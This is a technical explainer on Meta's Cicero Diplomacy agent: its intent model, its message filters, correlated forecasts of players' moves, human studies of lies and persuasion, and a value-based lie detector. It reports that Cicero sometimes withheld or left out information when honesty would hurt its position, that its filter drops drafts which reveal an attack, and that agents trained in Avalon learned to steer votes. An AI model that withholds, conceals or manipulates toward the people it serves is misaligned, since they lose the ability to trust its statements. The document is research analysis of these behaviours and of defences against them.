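Cicero's planner passes an intent to the dialogue model. Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the moves that sender and recipient would most likely make, this turn and over the next few, if nobody wrote anything more. If the intent has Cicero entering Bulgaria with its neighbour's support, the dialogue model might write a message requesting that support.

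To train such a model, the team needed human messages labelled with intents, but the records contain only what players wrote and what they later did. The moves they played make poor labels because a player may promise support and then attack, or may mean the promise and change plans ten messages later.

So the team trained a separate model to infer the moves from the conversation, and tried to keep lies out of its training data. They scored each turn by using an earlier dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", given what the players had said and done. They then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

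When labelling a message, the model received the conversation only up to that message, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. To infer the recipient's moves, it received only the messages between the two players. The team also added the invented confirmations described earlier ("I've entered those orders").

The final version scored 97% on the hand-labelled messages, up from 77% for the simplest version. Leaving out the suspected lies added the last four points, or about eight messages.

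The invented lines appear to rely on the same weakness as Russia's false thanks. This does no harm in labelling, because the label should record what a message proposes, whether or not anyone agreed to it. The lie score also relies on a correlation that isn't causal, since a complaint is good evidence of an earlier lie but didn't cause it. Correlations are safe to use here because the team was interpreting old messages, not choosing new ones for their effect.

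### Choosing what to ask for

During play, Cicero's half of the intent is the move it plans to make. For the recipient's half, Cicero considers only moves that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both in the planner's forecast of the recipient and in a model of what people would propose at that point in the conversation. It then asks for whichever of these moves helps it most. If no move qualifies, it uses the most likely human proposal.

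This limits how far wishful forecasts can mislead the agent. Cicero searches among moves the recipient might plausibly make, not among all possible sentences. It also chooses its own move before it writes the message, so the move doesn't depend on what the message is supposed to achieve.

Some of the risk returns when Cicero plans again, because the conversation it gives the clone then includes Cicero's own messages. If Cicero has written as though an ally had agreed to something, the clone may treat that as evidence of an agreement, which is the same mistake Ortega and colleagues' restaurant assistant made.

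Basing messages on real plans makes Cicero largely honest about the current turn, but it can reveal an attack to its victim. People seldom announce their attacks, so the dialogue model had few human examples to learn from when the planned move was hostile. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Cicero sometimes withheld a message or left something out when an honest answer would have hurt its position. Filters that discard messages can withhold information in this way without the agent ever stating a false plan.

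### Does the message match the plan?

The dialogue model sometimes writes messages that contradict the intent it is given. To catch these, Cicero compares the probability a clone gives to Cicero's planned move before and after adding a draft message to the conversation. If the probability falls by more than 0.005, Cicero discards the draft.

The clone is well suited to this filter, which depends on predicting what a reader would conclude about Cicero's plans. The clone learned from human records which messages tend to come before which of the sender's moves.

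Bakhtin and colleagues tuned the filter on 1,013 messages, of which experts had marked only 20 as contradicting the plan. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also discarded nearly 240 of the others (24%), so only about one in 20 discarded messages was a real contradiction. This loss may matter less than it seems, because a Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself found that most of the discarded messages were not clear contradictions but were poor or empty in other ways. In Cicero's games with people, the filter discarded about 19% of drafts.

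The comparison covers only Cicero's planned move, so Cicero can still contradict its earlier messages. In one test game, Cicero asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea.

### Does the message help the plan?

Another filter estimates what each message would do to Cicero's prospects. The dialogue model writes eight drafts, and for each one Cicero does the following:

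1. It adds the draft to the conversation as if it had already sent it.
2. It has the clone recalculate the anchor policy.
3. It runs piKL again from this new anchor to forecast the recipient's move.
4. It calculates the expected score of its own planned move against that forecast.

If the highest and lowest of the eight scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero drops the three lowest-scoring drafts and picks at random from the other five. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would act in about 15% of cases.

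Suppose Cicero plans to attack a neighbour's province. It expects a final score of 0.20 if the province is undefended and 0.14 if it is defended. If Cicero sends a vague message, it predicts a 60% chance that the neighbour will leave the province undefended, which gives the plan an expected score of 0.176. If it sends a message that hints at the attack, that chance falls to 20% and the expected score to 0.152. The difference of 0.024 is well above the threshold, so the revealing message is likely to be among the three that Cicero drops.

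In step 4, the recipient can respond only to what the message suggests about Cicero's plan, not to the plan itself. This is realistic, since players write their orders in secret.

Cicero's team chose the milder rule over always sending the highest-scoring draft because they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. This rule also weakens the optimiser's curse. In the earlier example of the curse, picking the best of eight messages would overstate the partner's chance of cooperating by 0.14 on average, while picking at random from the top five would overstate it by about 0.055.

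### Influence only through beliefs

A simpler design would train one network to predict the final score directly from the message. That network would learn any link between what players write and how their games end. If winners tend to write "good game", for example, it would predict a higher score for players who write it. In Cicero's filter, "good game" can score well only if the clone predicts that reading it will change the recipient's move in a way that helps Cicero.

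Bakhtin and colleagues say this imposes a causal structure in which "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". They say it "partially mitigates" the difficulty of telling language that causes an outcome from language merely correlated with it.

The correction is only partial because the draft still serves as evidence in the clone's forecast. Suppose Cicero is playing Russia and considers sending England the false thanks. The clone's probability for the convoy to Belgium rises from about 6% to 85%. Assume, as before, that Norway then has 10% and that going to Belgium would leave England 0.02 worse off. Counting only these two moves and averaging over Cicero's six anchor strengths, piKL's forecast of the convoy rises from about 2% to 52%. Planning has removed a good part of the error, but the filter would still rate the false thanks as very effective, even though a person who knows there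 was no agreement would probably ignore it.

The size of the error depends on what the recipient already knows. If Cicero writes that it is about to move into Burgundy, a human recipient can't see its orders and has to judge from the message, much as the clone does. People's past reactions to such messages are then a reasonable guide, as long as Cicero is about as honest as the people who sent them. If the message is about the recipient's own promises, the recipient already knows the truth, which the clone has to infer.

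Cicero probably avoids sending false thanks mainly because its filter only chooses among messages drafted by a model trained on human dialogue, in which thanks without an agreement are rare. One of the classifiers that screen out nonsense may also help. The team trained it on human conversations with one to three earlier messages deleted, so that it would learn to spot replies that don't follow from anything. Thanks for an agreement that appears nowhere in the conversation would look much like such a reply. But this classifier screens only the messages Cicero sends, not those it receives.

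### Measuring influence directly

To test the value filter, the team showed Diplomacy experts pairs of messages in 127 situations. The filter had kept one message in each pair and dropped the other. When the experts had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time (p < 0.05), which is only modestly better than chance. The test measured the experts' opinions of the messages, not how recipients responded to them.

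Wongkamjan and colleagues come closer to measuring influence. They recorded the moves human players planned before the talks began, and counted players as persuaded only if they switched to a move that someone had suggested. This measure excludes people who were going to make the move anyway. It may still attribute a switch to the wrong message, since a player can change plans because of something a third player wrote.

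Choosing messages at random would solve this, and Cicero already does so whenever its value filter acts, picking from the five remaining drafts. Any later difference in how recipients behave therefore can't be due to an existing friendship or agreement. Researchers with a log of the drafts could check whether drafts with higher forecasts led to better moves by the recipient. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. If the filter acted at the intended rate, about 800 would be usable, which might be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

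Another option is to remove the messages. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does this with language models that bargain over supply contracts by exchanging numerical offers and text. Without the text, the buyers' average share of the gains hardly changed, but the split shifted towards buyers for two OpenAI models and towards sellers for two Gemini models. Five other models showed no detectable change. Such a test measures the effect of having a conversation at all, but can't identify which messages matter.

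An agent can also learn from the results of its own messages. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Avalon, in which players have secret roles and vote on whom to trust. Rewarding only wins and losses gave unstable results, but the models learned to steer votes and team approvals when the reward reflected whether other players' decisions moved in the intended direction.

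These agents send the messages themselves and see what happens next, so they learn from interventions as well as from records of what people wrote. However, the other players were also language models, so an agent trained this way learns what influences those models. Such lessons can carry over badly to people, as He and colleagues' stubborn haggler shows.

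## Which correlations between players should a planner keep?

A planner that relies on too many correlations can be misled by a false message. If it relies on too few, it treats the other players as deciding independently, even when two of them have agreed on a plan in messages it did not receive.

### Agreements the agent cannot see

In Diplomacy, only the players who make an agreement know about it unless one of them tells somebody else, as *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025) notes. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Germany may have promised France support for a move into either Ruhr or Munich, and France will move into whichever province they agreed on. A third player can guess that they have a plan but not which province they chose.

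Suppose both plans are equally likely. The table shows the real probability of each combination and, in brackets, a planner's forecast if it predicts France and Germany separately and multiplies the two probabilities.

| | Germany supports a move to Ruhr | Germany supports a move to Munich |
|---|---|---|
| France moves to Ruhr | 50% (25%) | 0% (25%) |
| France moves to Munich | 0% (25%) | 50% (25%) |

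Each forecast is correct on its own, since each player chooses each province half the time. But the planner puts half of its probability on combinations that will not happen.

This matters if the planner has one army in each province, because neither can withstand a supported attack alone. Unless the two armies support each other, the planner is certain to lose one, but it estimates the probability at only 50%. In an example with invented values, supporting each other leads to a final score of 0.13, while using the armies to help an attack elsewhere leads to 0.18 if both survive and 0.10 if one doesn't. The planner values the attack at 0.14, the average of its two outcomes, and chooses it, but it will get 0.10.

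Cloning each player separately builds in this error. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas*, point out that if we assume players choose independently, cloning a group of N players is the same as cloning N players one at a time. The clones can match each player's habits and still miss all of the teamwork. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) makes the same criticism and lets each player's policy depend on what the others might do.

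Human games suggest that private talk helps players coordinate their moves a lot. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports how often players supported another player's unit, and counts such a support as effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. About the same share of all supports went to other players' units in games with private messages (14.4%) as in games without any talk (14.7%). But 23.6% of these supports were effective in games with private messages, compared with 7.7% in silent games and 12.1% in games where all messages were public. Talk may not explain the whole difference, because players in silent games also use support orders as signals, and a support can work as a signal without affecting a battle.

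In principle, players can coordinate in elaborate ways without help from an impartial outsider. *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* proves that four or more players can draw a joint plan at random among themselves, with any probabilities they like, so that each learns only their own part.

### Predicting players separately, then together

Cicero has to take into account that most players can't see its conversations and that it can't see conversations between other players.

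To protect its secrets, Cicero forecasts the moves of each of the other players in a separate two-player calculation. It runs piKL for 256 iterations between itself and that player, with anchor policies based only on the messages the two have exchanged. On each iteration, it samples moves for the remaining five players from a policy that takes no dialogue as input. So if Cicero is playing Italy and has discussed a move to Venice with Austria, its forecast of France's moves can't include a response to that plan.

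This produces six separate forecasts, which say nothing about how the other players coordinate with one another. Cicero puts that information back as follows:

1. It draws 1,000 joint moves, choosing each player's move independently from that player's forecast.
2. It gives each joint move a weight, using the policy without dialogue, which predicts all players' moves together.
3. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses the result as its forecast of the other six players.

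The weight of a joint move a is

w(a) = π(a) / Π π(aⱼ),

where π(a) is the probability of the whole combination under the joint policy, and the product multiplies the probabilities of the individual moves under that same policy. The weight is above 1 if the moves occur together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose the joint policy gives each of the two matching combinations of French and German moves a probability of 0.45 and each of the two mismatched ones 0.05. Each individual move then has a probability of 0.5, so the weights are 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Suppose also that France has told Cicero it is going to Munich, which raises Cicero's forecast of that move to 0.8. Germany has revealed nothing, so Cicero's forecast for each German move stays at 0.5.

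| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Separate forecasts multiplied | Weight | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Munich | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| Munich | Ruhr | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Ruhr | Munich | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The probability that the two moves match rises from 0.50 to 0.90. The probability that Germany supports a move to Munich also rises, from 0.50 to 0.74, because France's message is now evidence about Germany too. This is useful if France is honest, but if France is lying, one false message distorts Cicero's forecasts of both players.

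Wang and colleagues use the same ratio, under the name copula density. A copula is a function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from how each behaves on its own, and its density is the joint probability density divided by the product of the separate densities. Wang and colleagues first fit each player's individual behaviour and then the copula. If a football team brings on a substitute, they can replace the outgoing player's individual model and keep the copula, provided the roles still depend on each other in the same way. Cicero makes a similar substitution when it combines forecasts based on its conversations with a pattern of coordination learned without those conversations. But Cicero's weights can shift the individual forecasts, as they did for Germany, whereas a copula leaves them unchanged.

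The joint policy's inputs are the board and recent moves, which don't show whether France and Germany have actually talked. Its weights therefore reflect how players in similar positions usually coordinate.

The number of samples is another limit. Suppose the other six players form three pairs, and each pair has agreed on one of ten equally likely plans. If each player's move is drawn independently, a given pair's moves will match one time in ten, and all three pairs will match one time in 1,000. Cicero's 1,000 samples would then contain about one joint move in which every pair is coordinated, and the forecast would depend heavily on which one was drawn.

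### The agent's own move

The weights cover only the other six players. Cicero uses the same forecast of what they will do to evaluate each of its own possible moves.

Suppose Cicero is playing France and has made no agreement with Germany. In the joint policy above, when France moves to Munich, Germany supports the move 90% of the time, because the two have usually arranged it. But if Cicero decides to move to Munich, the chance of German support stays at 50%, since Germany can't see the order in time to react.

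Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, show the same mistake in self-driving cars. In their simulation, a human-driven car and a robot car are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human is driving at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally give way, but here it plans to accelerate hard. A model that treats this plan as an observation infers that the human is yielding, and predicts that the cars never collide. When the researchers simulated the robot carrying out the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, or braked much later than the model predicted.

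Ordinary accuracy tests favour the wrong model here. In recorded traffic, drivers choose their paths in response to the cars around them, so a driver's later path contains clues about what those cars did. A model that uses these clues predicts the recordings better. Tang and colleagues therefore propose checking whether a model's forecast for the next moment depends on what the robot plans to do later, which other drivers can't yet know. A leading prediction model failed this check on real traffic data.

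Cicero avoids the mistake in its final choice but not entirely in the earlier two-player calculations, where the sampled moves of the other five players depend on the move Cicero is considering. If people usually arrange a third player's help before making a certain attack, the calculation will tend to include that help even if Cicero never asked for it.

### Learning the effects of talk without any talk

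Cicero's value function also has to account for private agreements, because a position is worth less if two neighbours are likely to ally against the player who holds it. Simulating conversations in all the self-play games that train it would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained a clone to predict the moves of several players together from the board and recent orders. It predicts orders one at a time, using the orders it has already predicted, so a German support order can depend on where France is going. If the players in the records agreed on their moves in private, the clone learns the resulting pattern without seeing their messages. The team trained it on games with and without dialogue, and one of its inputs indicates which kind of game it is predicting. For Cicero, they set this input to a game with dialogue.

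The joint clone then serves as a single anchor policy for all seven players. In this version of piKL, which the team calls CoShar piKL (for "correlated and shared"), the new policy for a joint move a is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ),

where τ(a) is the joint clone's probability for the whole combination, and the sum adds up the expected scores of the players' individual moves. If the clone's predictions for the players are independent, this is the same as ordinary piKL.

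In the French and German example, suppose Munich is worth 0.03 more to France than Ruhr, Germany doesn't care, and λ is 0.03. The probability that France goes to Munich rises from 50% to 73%, but the two players' moves still match 90% of the time. With a separate anchor for each player, that probability would rise by the same amount, but the moves would match only half the time.

Self-play without such an anchor can damage coordination. After Paquette and colleagues trained their clone further through self-play in games without talk, 5.3% of its supports for other players were effective, down from 10.2%.

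There are too many joint moves to evaluate them all, so on each turn Cicero's training program sampled joint moves from separate policies. It reweighted them by how strongly the joint clone linked the moves in each one, much as Cicero does during play. The program then adjusted the policy slightly towards the result and trained the value function to predict the scores that this policy would lead to.

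In this self-play training, the value of France's move to Munich includes the German support that usually comes with it. This is reasonable because the simulated France represents a person who would normally have arranged the support first. An agent that knows it has no agreement would be wrong to count on that support.

### When does it pay to expect coordination?

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the joint policy by letting it choose moves for six players against one planning agent. The six scored a combined 52% when a joint clone chose their moves and 47% when the clone predicted each player separately. When each clone controlled one player against six coordinating clones, both scored 13%, so the difference came from coordination rather than from better individual moves. The policy trained through self-play scored 54% when it controlled six players, which is not clearly better than the joint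 clone. Coordination didn't make up for the lack of planning, since six players as skilled as the planning agent would have scored about 86%.

They also tested the same kind of agent with value functions trained in four different ways. The table shows the agent's average score against six clones that coordinated their moves, and in a mixed group of planning agents that each chose independently. The uncertainties are about 1 percentage point.

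| How the value function was trained | Against coordinating clones | Among independent planners |
|---|---|---|
| On games simulated by separate clones | 45% | 17% |
| On games simulated by a joint clone | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play, players assumed independent | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play with the joint anchor (Cicero) | 55% | 22% |

Cicero's value function did 8 points better than the other self-play version against players who coordinated, but 4 points worse among players who planned independently. The two training methods differ in more than how they treat correlation, so correlation may not explain the whole gap. But if Cicero's value function were just better trained, it should have won both tests. The most likely reason for the reversal is the one Bakhtin and colleagues give, that Cicero's version had learned to expect coordination, which the independent planners didn't provide.

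The first test probably overstates Cicero's strength. Its opponents' moves came from a joint clone like the one that anchored its training, so they coordinated in the way its value function predicted. Human players may coordinate less, or differently.

A correlation therefore helps a planner only where the process that produced it still operates. France and Germany's moves are linked because the two can talk, so the link is worth keeping as long as they can. The link between thanks and moves fails when the sender gives thanks for an agreement they made up.

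Players' choices can be correlated even when they can't talk. *Intrinsic correlation in games* explains that a player may reasonably expect others' choices to be correlated without any coordination, because their beliefs are correlated. For example, two Diplomacy players who have studied the same openings may make matching moves without exchanging a message. A planner for silent games should therefore learn from silent games how correlated players' moves are, rather than assume they are independent.

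## Did the safeguards work against people?

Cicero did well against people, but no experiment with human players has tested its planner or its filters separately. The best evidence on how it handles deception comes from later games in which players marked their own lies. In those games, people rarely persuaded Cicero to change its moves. That could mean it resisted false messages, or that messages of any kind had little effect on it.

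### The league games

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took up to two hours. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the six opponents in each game split the rest of the score.

Cicero's average score ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second to a player who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. If Cicero's league scores varied as much from game to game as its scores against clones did, the uncertainty in its average is about 4.5 percentage points, so its lead over an equal share of 14.3% is unlikely to be luck.

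Nobody ran league games with a version of Cicero that lacked the planner or the filters, so we can't tell how much either contributed. We also don't know how often opponents tried to deceive Cicero or how often they succeeded, because nobody counted. We can't infer this from its score, since an agent could fall for a trick in most games and still average a quarter of the score if it played well otherwise.

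The league also gave opponents little chance to find a weakness in Cicero. They did not know that one player was an AI, and they could not see usernames during a game. On average, each played Cicero about three times. Someone who discovered that false thanks worked on Cicero would not have known which player to try it on in the next game. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the AI's presence secret partly because, in earlier games without messages, some players had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it.

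The closest thing to a test of the planner is the simulated match-up in which a clone averaged 4.5% against six Ciceros. But clones lose just as badly to planners in games without talk, where nobody can send a false message, so most of the gap probably comes from the planner playing better in general.

### Did talking help Cicero coordinate?

Bakhtin and colleagues checked whether Cicero's conversations in the league led to better teamwork. They counted orders supporting another player's move, and called an order coordinated if that player made the move. They compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. They also worked out what Diplodocus-High, the agent for games without talk, would have ordered in the same positions.

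The table gives averages per game.

| Orders | Supports for other players' units | Supports that made a difference | Coordinated support moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's talk | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Cicero, final orders | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Talking added 21 coordinated supports over the whole league, or about one every two games. That closed roughly a third of the gap between Cicero's opening plans and human play.

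This comparison may understate the value of talk because it uses the moves other players made after talking with Cicero. If Cicero planned a support from the start and then persuaded France to make the matching move, the support counts as coordinated in both of Cicero's rows. The difference between the rows therefore shows how Cicero adapted to other players but leaves out much of its influence on them.

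The table shows that Cicero made some use of messages, most of which were presumably honest. It does not measure deception either. A more trusting agent might have coordinated more often and also fallen for more tricks.

### Games in which players marked their lies

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games to study communication directly. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Negotiations lasted ten minutes a turn. Unlike the league players, these people knew that at least one opponent was an AI.

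Players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. The researchers also trained a program to extract promised and suggested moves from messages, so they could compare these with the moves players made.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. A fairer comparison is between people and Ciceros playing the same power. Cicero finished with more supply centres on average with each of the seven powers. Its lead was smallest as Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and largest as Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

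People lied to Cicero between two and three times as often, per message, as they lied to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or about 5%, compared with 45 of their messages to each other, or about 2%. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead divide both numbers by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. That exaggerates the difference, because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other.

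The researchers suggest that people lied more because they believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. This is plausible, since Cicero doesn't model how a message affects a relationship over the rest of the game. Players could often tell which opponents were Ciceros. Their guesses scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report how often Cicero acted on those 273 lies, which would be the most direct evidence on its safeguards. They report how often suggestions of any kind led players to make moves they had not planned before the talks.

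| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were less than half as likely to change Cicero's moves as to change another person's. Cicero was also about half as persuasive as people were when writing to human players. Distrust may explain part of this, since players believed that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. But players were poor judges of honesty. Recipients spotted five of the 45 lies that people told each other.

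Cicero seems to have been more reliable than players thought. A program for detecting broken promises flagged 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. This fits the design of Cicero's filters, which discard drafts that contradict its planned move. The evidence is weak, however, because experts agreed with only about half of the program's flags in a sample. The program also missed lies about alliances, which don't mention a specific move.

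*Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a more recent experiment with another game of negotiation and conquest, supports the same conclusion. People kept 65.4% of their agreements, and the standard AI agents kept 70.2%. The reported uncertainties are 3.2 and 2.3 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Did Cicero win by talk or by tactics?

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy. Part of their evidence comes from 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three Ciceros could send messages and four could not. Those three either wrote normally, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old human games.

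The type of message made no clear difference. Ciceros that sent only messages about moves finished with 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

The interval is wide enough to include a useful effect, since an equal share of the board is only 4.9 centres. In the larger set of simulated games described earlier, a Cicero that neither sent nor used messages lost about 4 percentage points against six ordinary Ciceros. Neither experiment measures how much talking helps against people, who may stop cooperating with a player who sends nonsense.

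Random messages are also an easy test of the safeguards, because they seldom fit the position and nobody chose them to win an advantage. Russia's false thanks, by contrast, named a specific, plausible move that Russia wanted.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero's talk and tactics separately by offering each to human players as advice. In twelve games with 41 players, a program randomly chose every turn whether each player received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. The researchers then estimated how each kind of advice affected the number of centres a player gained or lost that turn.

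Players did slightly better when they received suggested moves, worse when they received only suggested messages, and best when they received both. Cicero's messages therefore seem to have helped only alongside its moves, but the effects were small and people rarely used the messages. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%.

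Gu and colleagues also report that when a player expressed interest in an alliance, Cicero sometimes recommended moves that the intended ally would see as hostile. This fault fits the view of Cicero as mainly a tactician. Players willing to give up a little for a partnership may have found such advice less useful.

Jonathan May, who worked on the 24-game study, puts the case more strongly in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an article from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school. He calls the messages Cicero sends during a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing, and says it doesn't react significantly to what others write. The study supports a milder version of this criticism, since Cicero did change its moves after some suggestions and, by the study's measure, broke fewer promises than people did.

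### Using Cicero's value function to flag lies

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Cicero's value function to build a lie detector, which Cicero itself lacks. They wanted to warn human players about offers that are too good to be true.

The method, called CTRL-D, first turns a message into a proposal, made up of the moves the sender asks for and the moves the sender promises. It then uses the value function to estimate counterfactuals, meaning what would happen if each player did or didn't go along with the proposal.

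Suppose France asks Germany to move an army from Munich to Silesia, and promises to keep its own army in Burgundy. Germany had planned to stay in Munich. If France is lying, it will attack Munich. With invented values, the expected final scores are:

- Germany gets 0.20 if it moves and France keeps its promise, 0.17 if it stays and France keeps its promise, and 0.11 if it moves and France attacks.
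- France gets 0.22 if it attacks after Germany has moved, and 0.15 if it attacks while Germany is still there.

Write i for the recipient and j for the sender. The proposed moves are âᵢ and âⱼ, and the moves the players would otherwise make are aᵢ and aⱼ. CTRL-D calculates three scores:

| Score | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | What the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer | uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ) | 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03 |
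| Switch | What the recipient loses if the sender breaks the promise | uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ) | 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09 |
| Edge | What a dishonest sender gains if the recipient accepts | uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) | 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07 |

High scores are a reason for suspicion because they mean that France's offer is attractive, that believing it could hurt the recipient, and that France would gain by breaking it. But an honest ally could make the same offer, so the scores don't prove that France is lying. A small neural network therefore uses both the scores and a numerical summary of the message's wording to determine whether to flag the message.

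Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network on about 1,800 messages from human games in which players had marked their own lies. They tested it on 1,000 other messages, 80 of them lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of all lies that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Language model, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
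| Language model, comparing promised moves with Cicero's forecast | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Earlier neural network trained to detect lies | 0.263 | 0.171 |

CTRL-D detected 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm, when Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word.

The language model was Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. When the researchers asked it directly, it flagged 45.5% of all messages, with precision barely above the 0.08 expected from flagging at random. It often treated any difference between a proposal and Cicero's forecast of the sender's moves as a sign of lying, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. A stronger model might do much better, so the result doesn't show that language models in general are poor at this task.

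The comparison also doesn't show how much the three scores contributed, because CTRL-D used the wording of each message as well and learned from examples of lies, while the researchers gave the language model only instructions.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal. When the researchers corrected by hand how the program had parsed the other 20, recall rose only to 0.300. Many lies in Diplomacy concern trust, excuses or what a third player has said, and a method that compares moves can't evaluate them.

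In a second test, on a large collection of games that Meta provided, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages. Human reviewers compared the senders' promises with their orders and judged 72.7% of the flags correct, so CTRL-D correctly flagged about 1% of all messages as lies. If 5% of the messages were lies, as in the games with marked lies, it caught about a fifth of them, close to its recall in the first test.

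Nobody has tested CTRL-D during live play or used it to correct Cicero's forecasts. It might help with false thanks, because Russia's message contains a requested move and Russia would gain if England made it. But the message promises nothing in return, so the Switch score would have little to measure. Opponents who knew about the detector could also word their lies more vaguely, since it needs explicit moves.

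### Safer dialogue, or less of it?

This evidence may mean that planning made dialogue safe to use. Cicero could act on a neighbour's offer when it made sense and reject it when accepting would do too much harm. The league results are consistent with this, since Cicero coordinated better after talking and still scored well in a game where players often break promises.

Alternatively, Cicero may have resisted false messages simply because planning gave messages in general little influence on its moves. It coordinated less than people did, and the content of its messages made no clear difference in games between copies of Cicero.

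Both effects occur because planning limits how far a message can change Cicero's own move, and it limits lies and honest requests equally.

The persuasion figures support the second reading. If half of the suggestions people made to Cicero were dishonest, which is probably far too high an estimate, and Cicero rejected all of them, its overall acceptance rate of 8.6% would mean that it accepted about 17% of the honest ones. That is still below the 21.1% that people accepted from each other. Resistance to lies is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Cicero was so hard to persuade.

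Rejecting an honest suggestion can be the right choice, because people mostly suggest moves that help themselves. Cicero was also the stronger player in these games, so its own plan may often have been better than a human's suggestion.

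## What can theory guarantee when imitated players face strategic ones?

Theory guarantees very little if a clone learns only from fixed records. A clone can copy its experts perfectly in every situation they faced and still lose badly to an opponent who steers the game into a new one. Ruling this out in general requires either records that cover such situations or an expert who can answer questions about them.

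### Two ways to measure a clone

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, give the example of an app that recommends routes to drivers and has learned from an earlier version of itself. One can ask whether drivers are as well off as before if they all follow the new recommendations, and whether any driver now has more reason to ignore them.

Write Jᵢ(π) for player i's expected total score when everyone follows the policy π, and Jᵢ(π, φ) for the same player's score when player i alone deviates in some way φ. With π_E for the experts' policy and π_C for the clones':

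value gap = max over i of [Jᵢ(π_E) − Jᵢ(π_C)]

regret(π) = max over i and φ of [Jᵢ(π, φ) − Jᵢ(π)]

regret gap = regret(π_C) − regret(π_E)

An invented game shows how much the two gaps can differ. Austria either keeps the peace, which ends the game, or attacks Italy. If attacked, Italy either defends or does nothing.

| Austria | Italy | Austria's score | Italy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace | – | 5 | 5 |
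| Attacks | Defends | 2 | 4 |
| Attacks | Does nothing | 10 | 0 |

An expert playing Italy would defend against an attack, so an expert playing Austria keeps the peace, and every recorded game ends peacefully. Austria's clone learns to keep the peace. Italy's clone has no examples of how to respond to an attack, so it may do nothing.

When the two clones play each other, both score 5, just as the experts did, so the value gap is 0. But a player who takes over Austria and attacks the cloned Italy scores 10 instead of 5. Against the expert, the same attack would have scored 2, so the experts' regret is 0 and the regret gap is 5. If Italy's clone chose at random, Austria would average 6 and the regret gap would be 1. Adding a million more peaceful games to the training data would not change these results.

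Tang and colleagues split the deviating player's gain into three parts. For Austria's attack, they are

(10 − 2) + (2 − 5) + (5 − 5) = 5.

The first part compares the clone's response to an attack with the expert's, but the records contain nothing about the expert's response. The middle part is what Austria would gain by attacking the expert. The last part is the ordinary value gap, which copying can bring to zero.

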